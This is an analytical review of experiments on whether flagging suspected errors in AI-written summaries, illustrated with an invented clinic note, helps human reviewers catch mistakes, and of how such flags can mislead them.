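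The tool achieved that precision despite the low base rate because it marked fewer than one in every 1,000 correct words, but it missed 24 of the 40 wrong ones. Recall was 55 percent for news, 44 percent for the clinical conversations and 23 percent for Reddit posts. These results are from 2024, and the procedure may have made the tool look better than it was, because the fact-checkers saw its marks before they looked for other errors. They might have accepted doubtful marks or read the unmarked text less carefully.

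### Marking more words with a threshold

Someone checking a medical summary might prefer more flags and fewer missed errors. Krishna and colleagues designed a procedure for this, called thresholded editing, which uses the model's own uncertainty as it writes the revision:

1. The model writes its usual revision, and the program records the probability of each word. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be parts of words.)
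2. The program reads from left to right until it reaches a word with a probability at or below a chosen threshold.
3. It replaces that word with the model's next most likely choice, and the model completes the sentence from there.
4. The program compares the new version with the old one. It keeps the change at that point and discards any differences further on.
5. It moves past the change and repeats the process until the end of the sentence.

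Suppose the model keeps the wrong dose, giving "50" a probability of 0.6 and "25" a probability of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the tool doesn't mark the dose, but with a threshold of 0.7, the program swaps "50" for "25" and the tool marks it. If the model also rewords "once daily" while completing the sentence, step 4 discards that change, which prevents a false alarm.

The procedure can also undo a good edit. If the model had correctly changed the dose to "25" with a probability of 0.6, and "50" was its next choice, a threshold of 0.7 would bring back the wrong dose and remove the flag. Overall recall still rose, so the procedure must have added flags to more errors than it removed them from.

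At the most generous setting, recall rose from about 40 to 60 percent and precision fell from 95 to 40 percent. Per 1,000 words with 40 wrong, the tool would find 24 wrong words instead of 16, and the number of correct words it marked would rise from about 1 to 36. That is 8 more wrong words for about 35 more false alarms. (A reader would see fewer than 43 extra flags, since neighbouring words can share one.)

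Anyone deciding whether to lower a threshold should look at these extra marks separately, because only 19 percent of them are right, compared with 40 percent of all marks. They are still much better than chance, since finding 8 more wrong words by marking text at random would take about 330 extra marks. The researchers also tried marking every word the model had given a low probability, but that worked less well than their procedure.

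### Setting the threshold by the cost of a mistake

Whether a flag that is right 19 percent of the time is worth showing depends on what the error could do and how long the check takes. Let p be the probability that a statement is wrong, L the cost of leaving the error in, and c the cost of checking. A flag is worth showing when p × L is greater than c, or

p > c / L

The effort of checking a flag and the harm of missing an error can both be measured in minutes of a doctor's time. Suppose checking a flag takes 20 seconds, and a clinic would spend up to 10 minutes to prevent a wrong dose. The clinic should then flag any dose with more than about a 3 percent chance of being wrong. If preventing a wrong follow-up date is worth only one minute, the threshold for dates is 33 percent.

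A single threshold for the whole note would make the system either miss dangerous errors or flag trivial ones. The table applies the rule to the clinic note, using invented probabilities and losses. A flag is worthwhile if the product in the fourth column is above 0.33 minutes, the time a check takes.

| Statement | Chance that it is wrong | Worth of preventing the error (minutes) | Product | Flag? |
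|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known drug allergies | 60% | 10 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Losartan 50 mg | 50% | 10 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Lisinopril stopped because of raised blood pressure | 20% | 5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Review in four weeks | 30% | 1 | 0.30 | No |
| Dry cough at night | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | No |

A single threshold low enough to catch the false reason for stopping lisinopril would also flag the cough and the follow-up date, because both have higher suspicion scores. Weighting each score by severity catches all three unsupported claims with no false alarms. It also puts the flags in order, so a doctor with time for only one check would start with the allergies. The reason for stopping lisinopril is worth flagging because another doctor who read the note might prescribe the drug again and bring back the cough.

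The rule so far assumes that reviewers fix all flagged errors and no others. A more exact rule would multiply L by how much the flag raises the chance of a fix. In the emergency department trial, clinicians removed most unsupported additions without flags but missed most wrongly expanded abbreviations, so flagging an abbreviation could raise the chance of a fix about four times as much as flagging an addition. For equally serious errors, the threshold should then be about four times as high for additions as for abbreviations.

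A designer can take the severity grades from existing safety practice. Asgari and colleagues graded the hallucinations that could affect diagnosis or treatment on a five-level scale inspired by medical device rules. The scale combines the seriousness of the possible injury with the number of patients affected, so a death is "major" if it involves one patient and "catastrophic" if it involves several. The hallucinations they graded were most common in the note's treatment plan section, so even a simple rule that lowers the threshold for flagging there would help. A clinic still has to decide how many minutes of review to give each grade, and doctors will disagree about that.

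The probabilities are harder to get right, because a detector's score is often not a true probability. Kim and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in models that check references. They consider an average gap below 0.05 excellent and one above 0.2 unreliable. The gap was 0.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.32 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

A score that was accurate in testing can also overstate the chance of an error when errors are rarer. Suppose a score of 0.9 meant a 90 percent chance of an error, or odds of 9 to 1, in a test set where half the sentences were wrong. In clinical notes with 15 wrong sentences per 1,000, the odds before seeing the score are 15 to 985 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for a sentence with the same score fall to 9 × 15/985, or about 0.14. That is a 12 percent chance of an error, which is still enough to justify flagging a dose but not a follow-up date.

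Setting a maximum number of flags per note, such as three, allows the system to show none. At the error rate that Asgari and colleagues found, most notes contain no hallucinated sentence. If the system always flagged the three most suspicious statements, all three flags in those notes would be false, though some designers might still prefer a fixed number because it keeps the workload predictable.

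### The passage, the reason and the replacement

A bare underline shows the doctor only that something may be wrong. The doctor then has to find the right part of the recording, so the check may take minutes instead of 20 seconds. By the rule above, a slower check raises the threshold, so fewer flags are worth showing. Whatever a designer attaches to a flag should therefore make the check faster without making it less reliable.

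The source passage is the safest thing to attach. Beside the losartan flag, the system could show the doctor's words, "losartan, 25 milligrams once a day", and a button that plays them. The doctor can then see the mismatch without trusting the detector's judgement. This works only if the system picks the right passage. In the GenAudit evaluation, 95 percent of the evidence sentences the tool highlighted were useful, and the tool found 91 percent of the evidence sentences the fact-checkers wanted. The evidence was enough to judge 86 percent of all summary sentences, but only 81 percent of those about clinical conversations, where relevant details may be further apart.

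Links to the source may also change how people read. *SUMMHELPER* (Slobodkin, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool in which users choose what a summary should contain and then review the result beside the source. Pointing at a summary sentence highlights the matching words in the source. Six people used the tool for one article and a plain editor for another. They examined the text closely with the tool, taking 11.1 minutes on average, compared with 7.0 minutes in the plain editor, where they typically skimmed the article and accepted the summary with few changes. The extra care may have come from choosing the content rather than from the links, and six people are too few to tell.

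An invented statement has no matching passage to attach, so its flag needs a short reason. For the allergy line, the system can only report that it found no mention of allergies in the recording. Reasons also help when a statement is partly right. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* describes a prototype that checks summaries of sworn testimony. In its example, the summary mentions a life insurance policy valued at $10 million, but the cited testimony supports the amount and not the words "life insurance". The tool marks the citation as insufficient and explains why. A lawyer who saw only an underline might find the $10 million in the transcript and dismiss the flag.

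The same prototype suggests corrections and lists facts missing from the summary, each with the page and line of the transcript. The paper argues that pointing out a flaw is not enough if the user still has to work out the correction. It doesn't report a test with lawyers, so it doesn't show that this design works.

A suggested replacement saves the most time when it is right, but fact-checkers rejected about one in five of the replacements GenAudit suggested. When the system flags the dose, it can show the doctor the source passage before suggesting "25 mg".

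### Passages compared with a model's explanation

The best evidence on what to attach comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe*, in which Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support. They gave 162 members of the public answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had replaced correct answers with plausible false ones.

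One group of 54 had the full article. The other two groups could not open it. One had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the other had an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
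| Wrong answers caught (estimated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance. But only 70 percent of the answers were correct, and the group with explanations accepted 86.5 percent, so it must have accepted many wrong ones. The last row estimates how many wrong answers readers caught. Accuracy counts the correct answers they accepted and the wrong ones they rejected, while acceptance counts every answer they accepted. Accuracy minus acceptance therefore equals the wrong answers rejected minus the wrong answers accepted. Since those two groups of wrong answers add up to 30 percent of all answers, the readers with explanations caught only about 12 of every 30 wrong answers.

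Their overall accuracy still looked respectable because they accepted nearly all the correct answers. The readers with passages rejected correct answers more often, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm them. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

The explanations did the most harm when the answer was a list or a summary, such as the main finding of a study. On these complex answers, readers with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. For simple answers, such as a location, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. By this standard, a dose is a simple answer, while the reason for changing a medicine is closer to a complex one.

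The explanations had an unfair disadvantage, though, because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer but prompted that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer, but often it must have defended one. A model prompted to look for mistakes, or to give the case for and against each answer, might have helped more. The participants also had no stake in the results, unlike a doctor who has to sign the note.

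A reason beside a flag is a case for the statement being wrong, so the equivalent danger is that a doctor accepts a false alarm and changes a correct dose. Irons and colleagues did not test flags, but their results favour showing the passage first and keeping the reason short enough to check against it. A doctor can check "The recording has 25 mg" by listening to the passage. If the reason is instead a paragraph on why 50 mg would be an unusual starting dose, the doctor could find it convincing without listening to the recording.

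## Whether readers catch more errors with flags

In the invented clinic, flags do better than silent correction only if doctors fix more than about 60 percent of the flagged errors. Several experiments have measured how much flags help real readers. In most, people caught more errors with flags than without, but they still missed many, including some that were flagged. Only one experiment used clinicians, and it had only three. The other readers were fact-checkers, office workers, online shoppers and translators.

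### Seeded errors in news summaries

Krishna and colleagues tested their editing tool, GenAudit, on people whose only task was to find errors. They had GPT-3.5 summarise BBC news articles. The summaries usually contained few errors, so they then prompted the model to insert more, which also gave them a record of where the errors were. Readers received the summaries in pairs. For one summary in each pair, GenAudit suggested edits and highlighted the evidence in the article. The other appeared on the same screen without this help. Readers had three minutes for each summary.

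Readers found 79.4 percent of the wrong words with the tool and 62.2 percent without it. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance (p < 0.02).

The researchers gave 23 people a qualifying test and kept the four with the best F1 scores, so the readers were unusually thorough and accurate. Together they checked 96 summaries. Less careful readers would find fewer errors unaided and might gain more from the tool, but they might also accept more of its mistakes.

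The main text of the study reports how many errors the readers found but not how many correct words they changed. Without the second number, it is hard to tell whether readers checked the suggestions or simply accepted them. Someone who accepted every suggestion without opening the article would still find more errors. Doing this with news summaries would cause little harm, because about 99 percent of the words GenAudit marked in them were wrong in the researchers' separate accuracy test. In summaries of clinical conversations, the figure was 91 percent, so a doctor who accepted everything would change more correct words.

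A rough calculation suggests that the readers kept looking for errors themselves. In the accuracy test, GenAudit marked 55 percent of the wrong words in news summaries. Suppose it did equally well on the seeded errors, and readers accepted every correct mark and searched the rest of the text as carefully as before. They would then miss only errors that both they and the tool overlooked:

expected recall = 1 − (0.38 × 0.45) = 0.83

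The actual figure of 79.4 percent is close to that. But the tool may have caught a larger share of the seeded errors than of natural ones, in which case readers must have ignored some marks or searched less carefully.

The tool also gave readers a mark, a suggested replacement and the evidence together, so the experiment can't show which of these helped, or whether an underline alone would have helped nearly as much.

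### One colour, two colours or an explanation

A more recent experiment separates some of these features. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 invent internal documents for fictional companies, so that nobody could know the facts in advance, and answer questions about them. The researchers put at most one contradiction and one unsupported addition into each answer, and left 37 of the 100 answers with neither.

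Twelve people, working in Japanese, each read 80 of these answers. With each answer in front of them, they had five minutes to take a quiz of three multiple-choice questions. The correct choices were in the documents, which they could open with a button. Each person used four versions of the screen, for 20 answers each, in an order that varied from person to person.

| Version | Quiz questions answered correctly |
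|---|---|
| No flags | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| One colour for contradictions, another for additions | 87.5% |
| Two colours and a short explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of flag clearly helped. The differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that two colours are better than one. It also doesn't rule out a benefit from explanations.

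Readers still tended to rank the versions with more information as more useful. They also opened the documents less often when they had explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12 for two colours alone. The evidence for this difference is weak, but it fits what Irons and colleagues found with explanations of AI answers. Several readers wrote that the explanations saved effort or let them answer at once. A vendor choosing by these readers' preferences would have picked the version with explanations, although it took more work to build and did not measurably improve their accuracy.

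GPT-5 was the detector in this experiment. It flagged all 104 sentences with inserted errors and only 19 of the 501 correct ones, so about 85 percent of its flags were right. GPT-5 had also written the documents and the answers, which may have made the errors easier for it to find.

To test the effect of wrong flags, Kamei and colleagues added a final round with 20 new answers and reversed the detector's labels in 10 of them. Readers answered 78.6 percent of the questions correctly for those 10 and 90.0 percent for the other 10. The lower score is almost the same as the score without flags, so wrong flags may have cancelled the benefit of flagging without doing much further harm. This comparison is rough because the answers were different and everyone did this round last. The researchers had also told readers that the flags could be wrong, which may have limited the harm.

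A quiz doesn't measure whether someone would correct a summary, and readers could get a question right because it was about a sentence with no error. But many people read summaries to learn something and never edit them. For those readers, a quiz is probably a better measure than a count of corrected words.

### Written criticisms instead of marks

A written comment can tell a reader what is missing from a summary, which underlining can't do. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model at OpenAI to write such comments about summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. One summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom, and the model wrote that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

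The researchers asked paid labellers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Half the time, the labellers also saw eight criticisms from the model, minus any duplicates, with the most promising first. They could adopt a criticism with one click and then edit it. Some summaries came from the model and some from people. For a third group, people deliberately wrote summaries with a hard-to-detect flaw and recorded what it was.

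Labellers found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent of the time with it. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether a labeller had found the flaw and whether each of the labeller's other criticisms was valid. The share judged valid barely changed, from 73 percent without help to 71 percent with it.

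Although that percentage stayed stable, the number of invalid criticisms rose. With help, labellers made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, up from 0.62. If 71 percent of their criticisms were valid, they also made about 0.39 invalid ones per summary, up from about 0.23. An invalid criticism does no harm when labellers are only listing faults, but a doctor who acts on one changes a correct line in a patient's note.

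The additional findings were also less important than the headline result suggests. Labellers found more faults of every severity, but most of the additional ones were minor. Most of the model's criticisms were about content the summary should have included, and labellers found modestly more inaccuracies. A clinic would care more about one wrong dose than about several details the note could have mentioned.

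The labellers had no time limit and were told to take long enough to be thorough, but on their own they still missed nearly three-quarters of the planted flaws. This may be partly because they were also told to read only as much of the source as they needed. It may also be because they were looking for all kinds of faults at once, and the planted one was designed to be hard to notice.

When labellers adopted the model's criticisms, they edited only 15.3 percent of them. The model had learned from criticisms written by the same pool of labellers, so it probably wrote in a way they found natural. Doctors might be less willing to adopt criticisms from a model trained by other people. The model is also four years old, and a current one would very likely write better criticisms.

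### Omissions in company profiles and medical summaries

The largest effect on omissions comes from a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Fortune (2024), 140 of Accenture's research professionals took part. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, and they could use as much or as little as they liked of a draft from ChatGPT. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes the three versions of the draft that they received at random:

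- One group had plain text.
- Another group had possible errors in orange, with a blue list below the draft of material that the prompt contained and the draft left out.
- The last group had the same marks and also purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt or other sources, and so was probably correct.

People with plain text detected 17 percent of the omissions. Those with error and omission marks detected 54 percent, and those who also had purple highlighting detected 48 percent.

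The effect on errors overall was smaller. The plain-text group missed 31 percent more errors than the other groups in the first task and 10 percent more in the second. These are relative figures, and the article doesn't give the underlying rates. For example, if people with marks missed 40 of every 100 errors, people without them would have missed about 52 in the first task and 44 in the second.

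Marking correct text appears to have been a mistake. The group that saw correct text highlighted in purple took 43 percent longer than the plain-text group in the first task and 61 percent longer in the second, and did no better on omissions than the group without purple. For the group that saw only error and omission marks, the increase in time was not statistically significant. In a clinic note, this favours flagging a doubtful dose and leaving an apparently correct blood pressure reading unmarked, rather than colouring every sentence red or green.

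Surprisingly, even the groups with marks missed about half of the omissions, although the blue text showed what was missing. Some participants may have seen it and decided their summary didn't need it, since they were free to choose what to include. Others may have relied too heavily on ChatGPT's draft. Between 60 and 80 percent of the submitted text was identical to it.

The marks came from what the researchers called a hypothetical tool, which was actually a combination of algorithms and people. They were probably more accurate than a real detector's marks would have been in 2023 or 2024. The researchers also deliberately left some errors unmarked. MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't report results for these errors separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether marking some text made people less careful with the rest.

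After the experiment, the three groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of what errors to look for. The flags apparently helped people check the current draft but didn't make them feel better prepared for the next one. If that is right, a clinic can't train reviewers by using flags for a few months and then switching them off.

The one experiment with clinicians is much smaller. For *CARE*, the checking layer for medical summaries, three clinicians read source records and summaries, highlighted important source sentences that the summaries had left out, and then edited the summaries. Flags appeared in a randomly chosen set of reviews. The clinicians' own highlights covered about 50 percent of the target omissions without flags and 60 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08).

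Judged by the study's reference labels, only 17.7 percent of the omission flags marked a real omission, or roughly 4 of the about 25 flags in each review. But only 15.2 percent of the sentences that the clinicians chose themselves were right by those labels. When clinicians and reference labels disagree this much about which missing facts matter, a low score for the flags is weak evidence of whether a clinician would want them.

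The clinicians also removed or rewrote 56 percent of the hallucinated sentences when they had flags. They left the other 44 percent unchanged, although they knew they were testing a safety tool. One clinician considered the omission flags more reliable, while another found the hallucination flags more helpful. There were only three clinicians, too few to take the comparison much further.

### Flags that prompted a second search

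Flags can also work by making people look something up again. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 120 people recruited online played the owner of a delivery business. Their task was to choose, from each of three pairs of SUVs, the one with more cargo space relative to its length. They could ask questions of a search tool built on GPT-3.

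One group of participants saw plain answers. A second group saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. A third group saw the same red marks, with the other measurements in green.

The first two pairs were easy, and nearly everyone chose correctly. For the third pair, the tool often got the cargo space wrong in its first answer. Among people who saw plain answers, 26 percent chose the right car, compared with 53 percent of those who saw red marks and 58 percent of those who saw red and green marks.

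The search records show why. Nineteen people with plain answers asked the tool to compare the two cars directly. It gave all 19 the right answer for the second pair and the wrong answer for the third, and hardly any of them asked a further question after either answer. People in the two groups with colours asked 5 follow-up questions after 24 such comparisons when the answer was right, and 15 after 31 when it was likely to be wrong. The flags therefore led people to do extra checking where it was needed, and didn't just make them more suspicious in general.

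The experiment made the error unusually easy to catch and correct. The researchers had secretly given GPT-3 the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the third pair, so low confidence coincided with error, and anyone who asked again received the right number. In ordinary use, a model is often confident when it is wrong, as the summariser might be about 50 mg of losartan, and asking it again may produce the same mistake.

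The closest equivalent for a clinic note is a flag that leads the doctor to the recording, which also gives a reliable answer on the second look. Even so, more than 40 percent of the people with coloured answers chose the wrong car. Some of them were shown a red number and didn't ask a second question, although it would have taken less than a minute.

The colours didn't make people think the tool was less reliable. The groups rated its reliability at 3.8 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between them.

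### Professional translators who disliked the marks

The results were much less encouraging for people who correct machine output for a living. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 professional translators for *QE4PE*. Six produced reference edits beforehand, 24 did the main editing task, and 12 judged quality afterwards.

The 24 editors corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The 64 documents were medical abstracts and social media posts. Within each language, three translators worked without marks and three worked with each of these kinds:

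- marks where at least two of three earlier translators had changed the text;
- marks from a program trained on human judgements of translation errors;
- marks where the translation model itself had been uncertain.

None of the marks made translators consistently faster. Compared with their own speed without marks, two-thirds of the translators were slower with them on medical texts, some taking twice as long, while two-thirds were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. The researchers suspect that marks on medical terms led to long terminology checks, while the problems in social media posts were often stylistic and easy to fix.

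In the Italian group, translators who saw marks from earlier translators changed 37 percent of the marked text, while colleagues who worked without marks changed 18 percent of the same text. For Dutch, the figures were 26 and 28 percent. The researchers suggest that cultural factors may be involved, but with three translators per group, differences in personal habits seem at least as likely.

These extra edits did not produce clearly better translations, since in most cases quality improved about as much without marks as with them. The translators did not find even the marks from earlier translators useful, though those are close to the best a detector could produce.

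The exception was the 13 critical errors that the researchers had planted before the experiment by, for instance, reversing numbers or negating statements. Translators with marks corrected 16 to 20 percent more of these errors than those without. This is the most relevant part of the study for the clinic note, because a wrong dose is much more like a reversed number than an awkward phrase.

Most of the translators nevertheless believed the marks had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Others noticed that some errors were unmarked, so they ignored the marks and checked every sentence. Kamei's readers, by contrast, gave high rankings to explanations that brought no measurable gain. Both studies suggest that users' opinions are a poor guide to whether flags work.

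### Why the results differ

The experiments used different measures, which makes it hard to compare their gains directly. An improvement from 62 to 79 percent looks smaller than one from 17 to 48 percent, but the first group had fewer errors left to catch. It helps to calculate what share of the misses disappeared:

share of misses avoided = (score with flags − score without) / (100 − score without)

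For GenAudit, this is 17.2 divided by 37.8, or about 46 percent.

| Experiment | Readers | Task | Without flags | With flags | Misses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | 4 selected fact-checkers | Find wrong words in news summaries | 62% | 79% | 46% |
| Kamei and colleagues | 12 readers | Answer questions about company documents | 78% | 84–88% | 29–43% |
| Saunders and colleagues | Paid labellers | Find a planted flaw in a summary | 27% | 45% | 25% |
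| MIT Sloan Management Review | 140 research professionals | Detect omissions in company profiles | 17% | 48–54% | 37–45% |
| *CARE* | 3 clinicians | Highlight omissions in medical summaries | 50% | 60% | 20% (may be chance) |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | 120 people recruited online | Choose a car after a faulty answer | 26% | 53–58% | 36–43% |
| Sarti and colleagues | 24 translators | Correct planted critical errors | Not given | 16–20% more corrected | Unknown |

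The results are more alike on this measure. In the results that allow the calculation, flags prevented between a fifth and just under half of the misses. This range doesn't predict how well flags would work in a clinic, because a missed word, a failed quiz question and a badly chosen car are very different kinds of error.

The selected fact-checkers found 79 percent of all errors, so they would probably pass the invented clinic's 60 percent mark, above which flags leave fewer errors than silent correction. The Accenture staff and the car buyers, who found 48 to 58 percent, would fall slightly short of it. If the clinic's doctors found errors at the same rate as these two groups, flags would leave about as many errors as silent correction, or a few more.

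Better flags should produce bigger gains, and most of these experiments had better flags than a clinic can expect. Kamei's detector was right in 85 percent of its flags partly because errors were common, with 104 in 605 sentences. At the error rate Asgari's team found in clinical notes, fewer than 30 percent of the same detector's flags would be right. Readers would then see about five false alarms for every two real errors, a much higher proportion than in the experiment.

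The car experiment was designed so that the model's uncertainty coincided with its mistakes. Without that design, marking uncertainty can fail to help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that marking uncertain words made people agree with an AI more often without reliably making them more accurate. *HoT* (2025) tested marks on supporting facts instead, and found that they made people better at judging right answers but worse at judging wrong ones.

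Flag quality can't explain the translators' results, however, because marks based on other professionals' edits did little better than automatic ones. The way translators work may matter more. They have to compare every sentence with its source anyway, so a mark saves them little searching. The Accenture staff were also professionals, but they were writing a summary from a draft and didn't have to compare the draft with the prompt line by line. A doctor who skims a note and signs it is more like the Accenture staff, and so has more to gain from flags. A medical coder who already checks each line against the record might find flags as distracting as the translators did.

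Flags seem to help readers whether or not their time is limited. GenAudit's readers had three minutes, while the labellers at OpenAI had as long as they wanted, and flags helped both groups. None of the experiments varied the time limit, so they can't show whether flags help more when readers are rushed. A reader with very little time might look only at the flagged sentences, and so catch the errors there but miss the others.

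The readers' task probably matters more. The fact-checkers and labellers had instructions to look for errors and nothing else to do. Doctors have many notes to read and other patients waiting, so they would probably catch fewer errors than the fact-checkers did, with or without flags.

The remaining difference is between planted and natural errors. Planted errors are usually clear-cut, because a tester needs to know for certain that they are wrong. They may also be easier for a detector to find. In the translation study, the marks based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors but matched the translators' ordinary edits much less well. With the same translators and marks, the study found a benefit for planted errors and almost none for overall quality. Most of the natural problems were probably too small, or too much a matter of taste, for a mark to make a difference.

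The clinic note contains errors of both kinds. The losartan dose is plainly wrong once the doctor hears the recording, so a flag on it should help about as much as these experiments suggest. The effect of flagging the lisinopril sentence is harder to predict. A doctor who checks it will find that the medicine did stop and that the blood pressure was "a bit high", and may dismiss the flag without checking whether "because" is correct.

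## How flags can mislead readers

A doctor who dismisses a correct flag on the lisinopril sentence is no worse off than one who never saw it. But flags can do harm if readers take less care over the rest of the note, trust all of it more, or see so many false alarms that they stop looking. A warning can also be too vague for readers to know what to check.

### Unmarked text looks checked

If the clinic note has orange marks on the dose and the allergy line, the other five sentences look as if they have been checked and found correct. They are less likely to be wrong than sentences in an unchecked note, so readers can reasonably check them a little less carefully. How much less depends on the detector's recall, which readers rarely know, and on the kinds of error it can find. A note with two marks also looks more thoroughly checked than a note with none, even if the detector can't find omissions.

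A rough calculation shows how much care readers can lose before flags do more harm than good. Let r be the detector's recall, v the share of flagged errors that readers fix, and w the share of unflagged errors that they still catch. With flags, readers fix this share of all errors:

r × v + (1 − r) × w

Suppose readers catch 40 percent of errors without flags, and fix 70 percent of the errors that are flagged. If the detector flags half of all errors, the share of unflagged errors that readers catch can fall from 40 to 10 percent before the flags do more harm than good. If it flags only a fifth, that share can fall only to about 33 percent. The detector may flag no omissions at all, and then any loss of care leaves more of them in the summary.

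The classic evidence that flags make readers less careful comes from spelling and grammar checkers. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues had students proofread a one-page business letter, half of them with Microsoft Word's red and green underlines. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported results for 33 undergraduates. Those with higher scores on a verbal test averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it. Those with lower scores averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it, so the higher scorers lost nearly all of their advantage when they used the checker.

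Those groups had only about eight students each, and the totals combine different kinds of mistake. The full experiment had 65 students and counted each kind separately. The underlines helped with errors that Word marked correctly. But higher-scoring students left about twice as many unmarked errors in the letter when the checker was on, and both higher- and lower-scoring students made correct text wrong because Word had underlined it.

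It is less clear that this happens with text from language models, and the Accenture experiment can't settle the question. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that allows a rough comparison. In it, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most also saw an AI search engine's answers, four of which were wrong. In two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt.

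Doubt on some answers does not appear to have made the others look safe. People who never saw any doubt were right on 33.0 percent of the questions that the AI got wrong. In the two groups that saw doubt on some answers, people were right on 32.8 and 43.6 percent of the questions where the AI gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt. The researchers did not test this comparison, and doubt on every other answer may keep people alert in a way that two marks in a long summary would not. However, one participant admitted assuming the AI was mostly correct when it "seemed confident".

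A builder can notice in ordinary use that flags are leading doctors to overlook unflagged errors if the doctors open the recording only from flags and make almost all their corrections in flagged sentences. A clearer sign is that readers catch a smaller share of the unflagged errors when the flags are on than when they are off.

One remedy is to treat every line alike. *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes a tool that prompts the reader to check the text line by line and gives no verdicts, so no line looks exempt from checking. In a test with 16 people, the tool significantly improved their ability to filter out distorted claims, but it took more time and mental effort than a tool that gives verdicts. At 20 seconds a claim, a hospital summary with 60 claims would take 20 minutes to check, which no ward could spare. A clinic could instead require readers to check every dose, flagged or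 not, and let the detector decide which other claims need checking. It could also print a note beside the summary saying what the detector covers, for example that it does not look for missing symptoms, though readers might soon ignore that too.

### Marks that make readers more trusting

Marks can also make the whole summary more convincing, because readers may take them as a sign that the system can reliably detect its own mistakes. Readers may also rely on the marks instead of checking the source.

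Villavicencio and colleagues found signs of both. They gave 192 people hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw plain answers, and another saw uncertain words highlighted in red, with darker red for greater uncertainty. A third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. The last group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer.

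| | Plain answer | Words marked | Steps scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | No significant change | 31.8% |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant change | 24.7% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% |

People who saw marked words agreed with right answers about six percentage points more often, and the increase for wrong answers was about the same. The marks did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, so their accuracy hardly changed. This is probably because the marks were based on word probabilities, so false statements to which the model gave high probability had little red in them and looked safe.

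The people who saw scored steps did less checking of their own, though they did not agree with the AI more often. One explained that the tool had already summarised "all key information". The researchers suggest that people used the diagram as a kind of internal check instead of an external one.

The experiment can't show that the size of the marked unit caused these differences, because the word marks used probabilities while the step scores came from the model's own estimates, and a heat map is a very different display from a diagram. The increase in agreement was also small and only just statistically significant. The participants had no source document to check against, whereas a doctor who sees a flagged dose can replay the recording.

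Marks that signal support are a separate case because readers have good reason to find them reassuring. *HoT* describes a method where a model highlights the key facts in a question and uses the same colour for the matching words in its answer. The researchers showed 63 students answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with or without the highlights, and gave them up to two minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

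With highlights, the students took 47 seconds on average instead of 62. They recognised more of the right answers (84.5 percent, compared with 78.8 percent without highlights) but fewer of the wrong ones (54.8 percent, compared with 72.2 percent). Results varied widely between students. If the two groups were about the same size, the gain on right answers could easily be chance, but the loss on wrong answers probably isn't.

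The researchers point out that models are usually right, so highlights should still improve accuracy overall. By their figures, if 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, highlights would raise the share of correct judgements from 78 to 82 percent, but they would also raise the number of wrong answers that people accept from 28 to 45. The second change matters more for someone checking a clinic note. If a tool coloured "losartan" in the note to match "losartan" in the transcript, the match would be correct, but a doctor might well assume that the dose beside it was correct too.

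Citations can also mislead readers. Sohn et al. (2025) cite evidence that showing a citation can raise trust even when the source is irrelevant. People who open a citation and find that it doesn't support the answer trust the system much less, but that only protects those who open it.

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) showed 208 IBM employees AI answers with several kinds of colouring and scoring, based on how well a source supported each part. In the first of two experiments, all six displays raised trust in the AI even though about half of the answer was wrong. The researchers see this as a useful correction, because people who had first rated the answer as inaccurate came to trust the system more, and the few who had rated it as accurate came to trust it less. But people who give extreme ratings at first tend to give more moderate ones the second time,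 whatever happens in between, so the pattern may have little to do with the displays.

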